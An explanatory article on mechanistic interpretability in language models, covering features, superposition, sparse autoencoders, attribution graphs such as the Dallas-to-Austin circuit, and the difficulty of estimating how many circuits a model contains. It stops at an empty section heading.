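# How many circuits a large language model contains, and how much of it has been mapped

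## Features, circuits and the claim that there are millions

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nobody writes its methods by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, and the resulting methods are somewhere in those numbers, unlabelled. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover these methods. Researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts inside the network that together carry out one piece of its computation, such as working out which state a city belongs to. So far they have described a small number. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company expects a model to contain millions of circuits.

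### Inside a transformer

Practically all of the models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the change that one layer makes to one token's vector h as a plain sum:

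h(after) = h(before) + a + f

Here a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector works as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. A part in layer 2 can therefore pass information to a part in layer 9 without the layers between them having to relay it.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight to give to each earlier token, and what to copy from it. An MLP works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the results, and multiplies by a second matrix. The values between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its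 vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often study, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, which makes 144 heads in total.

### Features and superposition

Heads and MLPs are large parts that do many unrelated jobs, so most recent work starts from features, which are smaller. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that represents one property of the input or of the upcoming output. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a model given the token "dog" may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

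Some features can be found in single neurons, but some neurons respond to more than one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this make connections much harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible links between meanings.

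The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones along directions that were no longer at right angles to each other. This causes interference, since one feature switching on looks like others switching on slightly. But rare features seldom occur together, and the network's nonlinear step can filter out faint signals, so the benefit of storing more features often outweighs the interference. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular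 directions than it has dimensions, so the number of neurons in a model sets no obvious limit on the number of features. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over to real networks.

To pull the features apart again, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. Its encoder turns an activity vector x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum:

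x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector. Each d is a direction, each direction counts as one feature, and the full list of features is the dictionary. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of the f's, and the penalty is what pushes most of them to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One of their features responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and to pictures of it as well.

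A sparse autoencoder breaks down a layer's activity but does not show how the model computed it. To study that computation, researchers turned to transcoders. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activity, while a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting transcoder features for all the MLPs produces a replacement model, which behaves roughly like the original but has more readable parts.

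Some researchers doubt that tracing circuits requires sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they built a circuit-tracing method directly on the neurons.

### The Dallas circuit, step by step

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. The standard example in language models is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data.

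Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Haiku's internal computation using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They built a replacement model for Haiku. For the prompt being studied, they fixed the attention patterns at the values the original model had produced and added error nodes, which carry whatever part of the activity the features fail to reproduce. With these held fixed, the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the path between them. An attribution graph shows all of these influences.

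The raw graph is unreadable, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and the researchers group those with related meanings by hand.

In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of some capital. The "Texas" features and this group both activate another group that promotes saying "Austin". The graph therefore includes a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although Lindsey and colleagues found that it coexists with "shortcut" reasoning.

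A graph of a stand-in model is weak evidence about the original, so the researchers tested Haiku itself by changing its features. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and inserted the California features from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

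The result has held up in other models. *MicroLens* (2026) reports the same outcome from the same swap in Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. In that model, a tool that translates the residual stream into words finds "Texas" at the Dallas token as early as layer 7. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a test of 100 questions of this form, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. An automatic pipeline found a group of features for the middle step in 97 questions. In two of the other three, the graph contained the right feature, but the pipeline had not grouped it.

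The circuit's boundary is less clear than its core. *ADAG* (2026) presents a graph for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with many weak groups that concern other states and their capitals and hardly affect the answer. The probability of "Austin" was 52.7% after an intervention on the group labelled "Dallas Texas", and 96.9% after one on a group related to two-word capitals. Researchers have to decide whether groups like the second one belong to the circuit.

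An attribution graph also covers only one run of the model. In an August 2025 post, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from several organisations call these graphs "execution traces". A trace can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but it does not directly show how the model stores facts about capitals in general.

### What Amodei wrote

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders, but only a small number of circuits, through a manual process. (The replacement model for Haiku also has 30 million features, but that is a different dictionary for a different model.) He wrote that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model", so the 30 million are probably a small fraction of the total. Anthropic was working on ways to automate the search for circuits, he wrote, because "we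 expect there are millions within a model that interact in complex ways".

The essay does not explain how Amodei arrived at millions, define what counts as one circuit, or give the size of model he had in mind, so readers cannot check the figure from the essay alone. It is the expectation of an expert who is well placed to judge, since his company did much of the work in question, but who was also arguing for more investment in that work.

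It is unclear how the two expectations fit together. Suppose a small model holds a billion concepts, each of which takes part in at least one circuit, and suppose "millions" means five million. Then the average circuit must contain at least 200 concepts, and more if circuits share concepts. They surely do, since "Texas" must be useful for many questions besides this one. Yet Olah and colleagues often worked with circuits of fewer than a dozen features. Perhaps typical circuits are much bigger than the ones people draw. Perhaps "millions" is too low, a billion is too high, or many concepts belong to no real circuit.

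What counts as one circuit also varies in the Dallas example. Amodei describes two circuits, one from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* treats the whole route as a single circuit with two hops.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei put the number of features that Anthropic could by then identify at tens of millions. He also mentioned circuits for rhyming, for reasoning about other minds and for the Dallas question, but his passage on interpretability does not give a number of circuits, either found or expected.

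### The circuits people have mapped by hand

The first circuits were found in vision models. After what they describe as thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues showed how InceptionV1 builds curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors, dog-head detectors from those for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and car detectors from those for wheels and windows. They said they had "only scratched the surface" of that one model.

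The earliest well-understood circuit in language models is the induction circuit, which Anthropic researchers found in a toy model in 2021. It needs only two attention heads to continue repeated sequences. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with a text that contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D" again. At the position of "urs", the first head has recorded that the previous token was "D". At the new "D", the second head finds that record and promotes "urs" as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) examined these heads in connection with in-context learning, the tendency of a model's predictions to improve as a text gets longer.

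*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was a much larger effort, which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Unexpectedly, certain heads push against the correct answer, and backup heads take over the copying only when the experimenters disable the regular name movers.

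The analysis by Wang and colleagues was the largest of its kind they knew of at the time, but it covers only the bulk of one grammatical task in a small model. They left out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task at all when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled. The circuit they found also failed the hardest of their tests.

Anthropic published its case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes them as simple tasks representing ten important behaviours. The Dallas question is one of them. In another, Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, and features for the rhyme word "rabbit" are active before it begins the line that ends in that word. In a third, it adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum roughly and one that computes the last digit exactly. These examples are successes, but Lindsey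 and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, and even where the method worked, they thought they had captured a small fraction of the mechanisms.

That makes about fifteen circuits across four networks. The list leaves some out, such as the work on how GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons, which the joint post of August 2025 mentions. By then, users of the public website Neuronpedia had also generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs, but somebody has to interpret and test a graph before it counts as a mapped circuit. No plausible addition would bring the list close to a million.

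Ten behaviours in Haiku would be a thousandth of one percent of one million circuits. That calculation treats each behaviour as one circuit and every circuit as equally important, which is hard to defend because an induction circuit can help with any text that repeats itself, while the Dallas circuit helps with very few texts. For a percentage to mean much, researchers would need a way to estimate the number of circuits in a model without being able to list them. They would also need to decide whether the percentage measures the share mapped of the circuits, of the model's parts, or of the work the model does on ordinary text.

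## What counts as one circuit

Nobody can estimate the number of circuits in a model without first deciding what one circuit is. Researchers use "circuit" for at least four different things. Depending on the definition, a single skill, such as adding two numbers, can have anywhere from one circuit to several million.

### Four units in use

In work like that of Wang and colleagues on GPT-2 small, a circuit is defined for a particular task. The researcher treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another through the residual stream. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The circuit is a small set of edges that is enough for the task, and a program now usually finds it. For every edge, the program estimates how much the model's answer would change if the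 edge carried its value from a different prompt. It averages each edge's estimates over hundreds of prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages. This gives one circuit per task, so the number of circuits in a model is limited only by how many tasks people can think of.

An attribution graph, like the one for the Dallas question, covers a single prompt. If each graph counts as a circuit, the number of circuits has no upper limit, because one can always write another prompt. Many of the graphs will share large parts, though.

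A circuit can also be a link between two features, or a small group of links. Ameisen and colleagues read such links directly from the weights of their replacement model. Features write and read along fixed directions, so the direct link between two of them has a fixed strength:

V = (d₁ + d₂ + …) · e

where the d's are the directions that the earlier feature writes before the later feature reads, and e is the direction along which the later feature reads. The trouble is that millions of features share the residual stream, so practically every pair has some link, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out much of this interference by weighting each link by how strongly its two features are active together on real text. Many more of the top links then made sense. But the filter also promoted some links with a tiny V, so the number of "real" links depends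 on the filter and on where one sets the cut-off.

Other researchers split the weight matrices themselves into simple pieces that the model uses separately, known as parameter subcomponents, and count those.

### How many circuits add two numbers

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. For each of the two numbers, some features respond to the last digit, some to the exact number and some to its rough size. At the equals sign, further features combine this information. One group responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes sums ending in 5. Another combines "about 30" with "about 59" and leads to features for sums near 92. A pathway of middling precision runs alongside these two. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and it wins because it has support from all the pathways. (Anthropic's simpler summary of this example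 counts only two paths.)

The model cannot skip the combining step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. It follows that, for any feature f that reads the two numbers directly,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the feature is active on 1+4 and on 2+3, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature also responds to 1+3 or to 2+4. No single feature can recognise "the sum is 5" in one step, so the model has to use a collection of smaller lookups.

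The researchers could disrupt the pathways separately. When they suppressed the features for a last digit, the last-digit pathway collapsed but the rough one stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit pathway. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. With "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, so the exact wrong answers do not mean much.

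To get beyond one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues looked at all 10,000 problems from 0+0 to 99+99. In their smaller 18-layer test model, 2,931 features are prominent on these problems. The links among such features mostly make sense, running from features for the input numbers to lookup features to features for the sum. This larger graph is a general version of the graph for 36+59, and one could reasonably call all of it the addition circuit. Or one could count in several other ways:

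| What counts as one circuit | Circuits for two-digit addition |
| --- | --- |
| Everything the model uses for the task | 1 |
| A pathway that researchers can disrupt separately | 2 or 3 |
| One feature with the links into it | 2,931 |
| The graph for one prompt | up to 10,000 |
| One link between two features | up to about 4.3 million |

The last figure is the number of pairs that 2,931 features can form, and many of those links will be interference or too weak to matter. The 10,000 is also inflated, because one lookup for 6 and 9 can serve any of the hundred problems in which the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Still, counting links could give "millions of circuits" for two-digit addition alone.

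### Circuits that every task shares

Counting circuits by task is useful because people can at least list tasks. But it only works if different tasks have different circuits, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that whether they do depends on the size of the parts.

They studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task from Wang and colleagues, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest scores. The task's circuit was the set of parts selected in at least half of the examples. They argue that a good circuit should be consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples, and specific, meaning that removing it hurts its own task more than removing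 another task's circuit would.

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of a task but hardly specific to that task. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for an individual example, but removing it lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific but less consistent. The difference between the two accuracy losses grew to 29.4 points, while the task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the circuit for an individual example.

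Part of the explanation is that whole MLPs are involved in nearly everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which suggests that some components are shared only because the model needs them for everything. Overlap alone may therefore not show that two tasks share an algorithm. Earlier work on GPT-2 Medium found that 78% of the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit also appear in the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The researchers took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm, which may be right in that case.

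Addition was the exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in addition's circuit but not in the circuit it was paired with, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. So even at this coarse scale, a task can rely on components that matter much less to other tasks, though only one in six tasks in this sample clearly did.

Describing circuits in terms of larger parts therefore gives a lower count. With large parts, six tasks come out as something close to one circuit, whereas with small parts, a thousand addition problems start to look like a thousand different circuits. Sparse autoencoder features do not obviously offer a compromise, since in a preliminary test on Google's Gemma-2-2B they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

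Some of the variation also comes from the tools. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods to find component-level circuits for the same task, and the two circuits had an overlap of 0.23 (shared parts divided by parts in either circuit). With one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

### One task, several mechanisms

A program that averages scores over a dataset returns one circuit whether or not the model treats all the examples in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by running such a program on a mixed dataset. Half the examples were additions, and the other half were questions about which object is in which box, a task known as entity binding. A circuit's faithfulness here is 1 if the circuit alone restores the model's full preference for the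 right answer, and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on the boxes and only 0.12 on addition, so these are clearly different mechanisms. But the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, matching or beating each specialised circuit on its own task. Some 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the specialised circuits. The program had combined two circuits into one, and the usual quality score did not reveal this.

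The same thing could happen unnoticed within a single task. To find out, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

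This raises the count, but it is hard to say by how much. Only the 7 pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the larger mechanism may contain the smaller one. None of the five addition pairs failed in both directions; three transferred both ways and two transferred one way.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small has to match a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Because people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. They suggest instead defining a task as a set of examples that engage the same circuit. This is appealing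 because the boundaries between tasks would then depend on the model, but it still requires a rule for when two circuits are the same.

Shared edges may be a bad rule for deciding whether two circuits are the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model copies a sequence it has already seen, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran the circuit search three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models (open research models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits. The circuits differed in their edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. Comparing edges alone would therefore suggest that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

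But the differences had no detectable effect on function. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one band also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules used different components, and their method detected the difference. The tests could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points, or specialisation among features inside a component. Within those limits, the fifteen circuits per model amount to one mechanism, which lowers the count.

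These results conflict less than they appear to. Rai and colleagues also included a sequence-copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. So both teams found that copying is one mechanism, and most of the failures Rai and colleagues saw came from entity binding. Wu and colleagues' evidence is weaker on this point because it is mainly low edge overlap, which Makou and colleagues also observed in circuits that turned out to be interchangeable.

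Circuits that overlap little do not always share a mechanism, however. Mahale ran the search for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Fewer than half (7,561) returned a circuit, and 3,218 distinct circuits were found in all. A typical pair shared 4% of its edges, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than would be expected by chance. The most common result attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers. Many of these circuits are probably poor descriptions of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, since it seems unlikely to have thousands of mechanisms for doing so. If so, the number of circuits that a search returns is weak evidence of how many the model contains.

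### More than one valid circuit

Even if we fix the task, the examples and the settings, many different circuits could reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether circuits are identifiable, using networks so small that they could check every candidate.

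One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them got every answer right. Each of these circuits also had many interpretations, with an average of about 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activity.

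Nobody can list all the subnetworks of a larger model, so Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched only part of one, a classifier for handwritten zeros and ones. The image enters through 784 inputs and passes through two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. They cut the network at the first three-neuron layer and recorded the values that reach it for real images. The part after the cut has only 21 connections, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in it. Any valid circuit in the earlier part can continue through any of these, so if the earlier part has even one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

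Some of the 3,209 circuits may differ only by connections that have no effect, so the classifier doesn't necessarily recognise digits in 3,209 different ways. But the result does show that reproducing the behaviour is too weak a standard to identify a single circuit. There is some reason to expect fewer valid explanations in language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to do far more than that with its weights. However, the number rose steeply with the size of the network.

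Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for the Mary-and-John task, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. After 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

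Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task and no privileged one, but their data may also fit a small core with many possible additions. The 11 common edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three edges gave 86.7%. When the researchers removed those three edges from the circuits already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as guessing between two names. When they banned the three edges from the search itself, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. However, they could find good circuits without the three edges after splitting the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. The Mary-and-John task may therefore be two tasks for GPT-2, each with its own alternative circuits.

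### Whether stricter tests leave one circuit

Reproducing the model's answers is arguably too lenient a test for a circuit. Most candidates might be ruled out if a circuit also had to contain no unnecessary parts and if removing it had to disable the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, but they found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

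Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these demands into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the performance of the full model.
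- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random.

Researchers applied the tests to six published circuits. The two synthetic circuits, in transformers compiled from a known program, passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, and a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions passed only the one for minimality. The Mary-and-John circuit and the "greater than" circuit, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the Mary-and-John circuit and 50% of those in the "greater than" circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

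The independence test bears most directly on uniqueness. If a second complete circuit existed elsewhere in the model, the model could still do the task after losing the first. The induction circuit passed this test, which is decent evidence that it has no complete duplicate. But the only two natural circuits that passed any of the tests came from toy transformers. If a circuit had to pass all three tests to count, none of the four natural ones would qualify. That standard seems too strict, because Shi and colleagues also found that the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so those two circuits captured something real, though imprecisely and incompletely.

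Two experiments in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) show that better causal tests can rule out bad candidates. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answers questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, he had found part of the circuit for capitals. But when he gave the 12 neurons the values they take on questions about other capitals, the answer barely changed. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and he found no evidence that they carry information about a particular country.

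His other experiment used two-step riddles in three small models. For example, to answer one question about The Lion King with "Scar", the model must first identify Simba. Yavuz gave 12 neurons the values they have when Simba is the answer to a direct question. This made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

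These alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. If it holds up, part of the apparent redundancy arises because weak preferences are easy to reverse, and stricter tests would narrow the candidate circuits considerably in some cases. So far, nobody has shown that such tests leave exactly one circuit in a language model of realistic size.

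### What a count has to state

A circuit count means little without the unit, the size of the parts (components, neurons or features) and the range of inputs. It also needs a threshold for what qualifies as a circuit and a rule for when two circuits are the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats doing the same thing as the minimum standard for matching circuits across models. The results on copying suggest a similar rule within one model, which is to test whether each circuit works on the other's examples before counting them as two. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, would also have researchers list the assumptions behind a claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail.

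Amodei's estimate of "millions" of circuits doesn't specify what counts as one, and its plausibility depends on the definition. If a circuit is the graph for one prompt, millions is far too low. If it is a set of heads and MLPs for one task, millions is probably too high, since a model has only a few hundred such parts and reuses them across tasks. If it is any link between two features, addition alone might account for a million. Amodei sees two circuits in the Dallas example, which suggests that he means small groups of linked features. An estimate of how many such groups exist has to start from the number of features.

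## Counting from dictionaries of features

The obvious way to count features is to train increasingly large dictionaries until new features stop appearing. Templeton and colleagues trained three of increasing size for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and new features kept appearing. They also found a regular relationship between a dictionary's size and how common a concept must be to have a feature in it. Researchers can extrapolate from this relationship to estimate the number of features, but not yet the number of circuits.

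### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained its sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many of the entries turned out to be dead, meaning that they stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, and the dead share rose steeply with size:

| Dictionary | Entries | Dead | Alive features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
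| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity.

To test whether a concept had its own feature, the researchers gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then explained what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but it would just barely pass with "especially" instead of "such as".

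Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London when asked, and can name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in the 34M dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found.

### The frequency rule

The concepts with features were mostly the common ones. Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and estimated how often each name occurs in text like the dictionaries' training data. For each dictionary, they looked for the frequency at which a concept becomes more than 50% likely to have a feature. This threshold was always slightly below one divided by the number of alive features:

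threshold frequency ≈ 1 / (number of alive features)

To have an even chance of having a feature, a concept needed to occur about once in a million tokens for the 1M dictionary and once in 12 million for the 34M dictionary. Within each dictionary, the threshold was roughly the same for all four categories. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by each dictionary's number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

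By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary with about a billion alive features, 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the entries were dead, as in that dictionary, the new one would need nearly three billion entries. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, ten times as many features would also require ten times as much training text.

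The test for dead features would also have to change. A feature active on one token in a billion has a 99% chance of being inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens, and the test would then count it as dead. Even in the 34M dictionary, some "dead" entries may just be very rare.

The evidence for the rule comes from only one layer of one model, and from concepts with unambiguous one-word names. The frequencies are approximate, since a search for "lead" also finds the verb. The dictionaries also contain features for concepts whose frequency is hard to count, such as sarcasm or a particular kind of coding error. Because the autoencoders' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, Templeton and colleagues could not say which of the two determines whether a concept gets a feature.

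### Why the rule gives no total

A possible explanation for the rule is Zipf's law, which describes how often words occur in ordinary text. Under this law, the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n, so the millionth concept is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth:

frequency of the nth concept = C / n

Suppose a dictionary with N alive features covers the N most common concepts. If concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, the rarest of these concepts has frequency C/N, where C is a constant. If C is slightly less than one, this matches the threshold the researchers observed, though they offered the connection to Zipf's law only as speculation.

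If the law does hold, it sets no upper limit on the number of features. Each time the frequency falls tenfold, the number of concepts at least that common grows tenfold. Any total therefore depends on an assumption about how rare a concept can be in the training text and still have its own feature in the model. A cut-off of once in a billion tokens gives about a billion features, and a cut-off of once in a hundred billion gives about a hundred billion. The dictionaries don't show which cut-off is right. Amodei's "billion or more concepts" would fit the first, although it is unclear whether he got the figure this way.

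Two papers give some independent support for a Zipf-like curve. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes autoencoders that fix in advance how many tokens each feature is active on. Setting these numbers by a Zipf distribution recovered over 10% more of the model's performance than giving every feature the same number. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports direct measurements of feature frequency in three dictionaries. In the middle of the range, the frequencies roughly followed a power law with an exponent between −1.0 and −1.2, close to the −1 of Zipf's law.

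A small change in the exponent greatly changes the estimate when the curve is extended far. Extending it from 12 million features to concepts that occur once in a billion tokens gives a billion features with an exponent of −1, but only about 480 million with −1.2. The measured frequencies also dropped more sharply among the rarest features, which could mean that rare concepts are scarcer than Zipf's law predicts. However, the sample had only 100,000 tokens, so it provides very little evidence about anything that occurs once in a million tokens or less.

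Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no estimate of how many features there are and no way of knowing when they had found them all. They thought it "quite likely" that they were orders of magnitude short, even for the single layer they studied. Two orders of magnitude above 12 million is 1.2 billion, so their guess is at least compatible with a figure of a billion.

### Dictionaries since 2024

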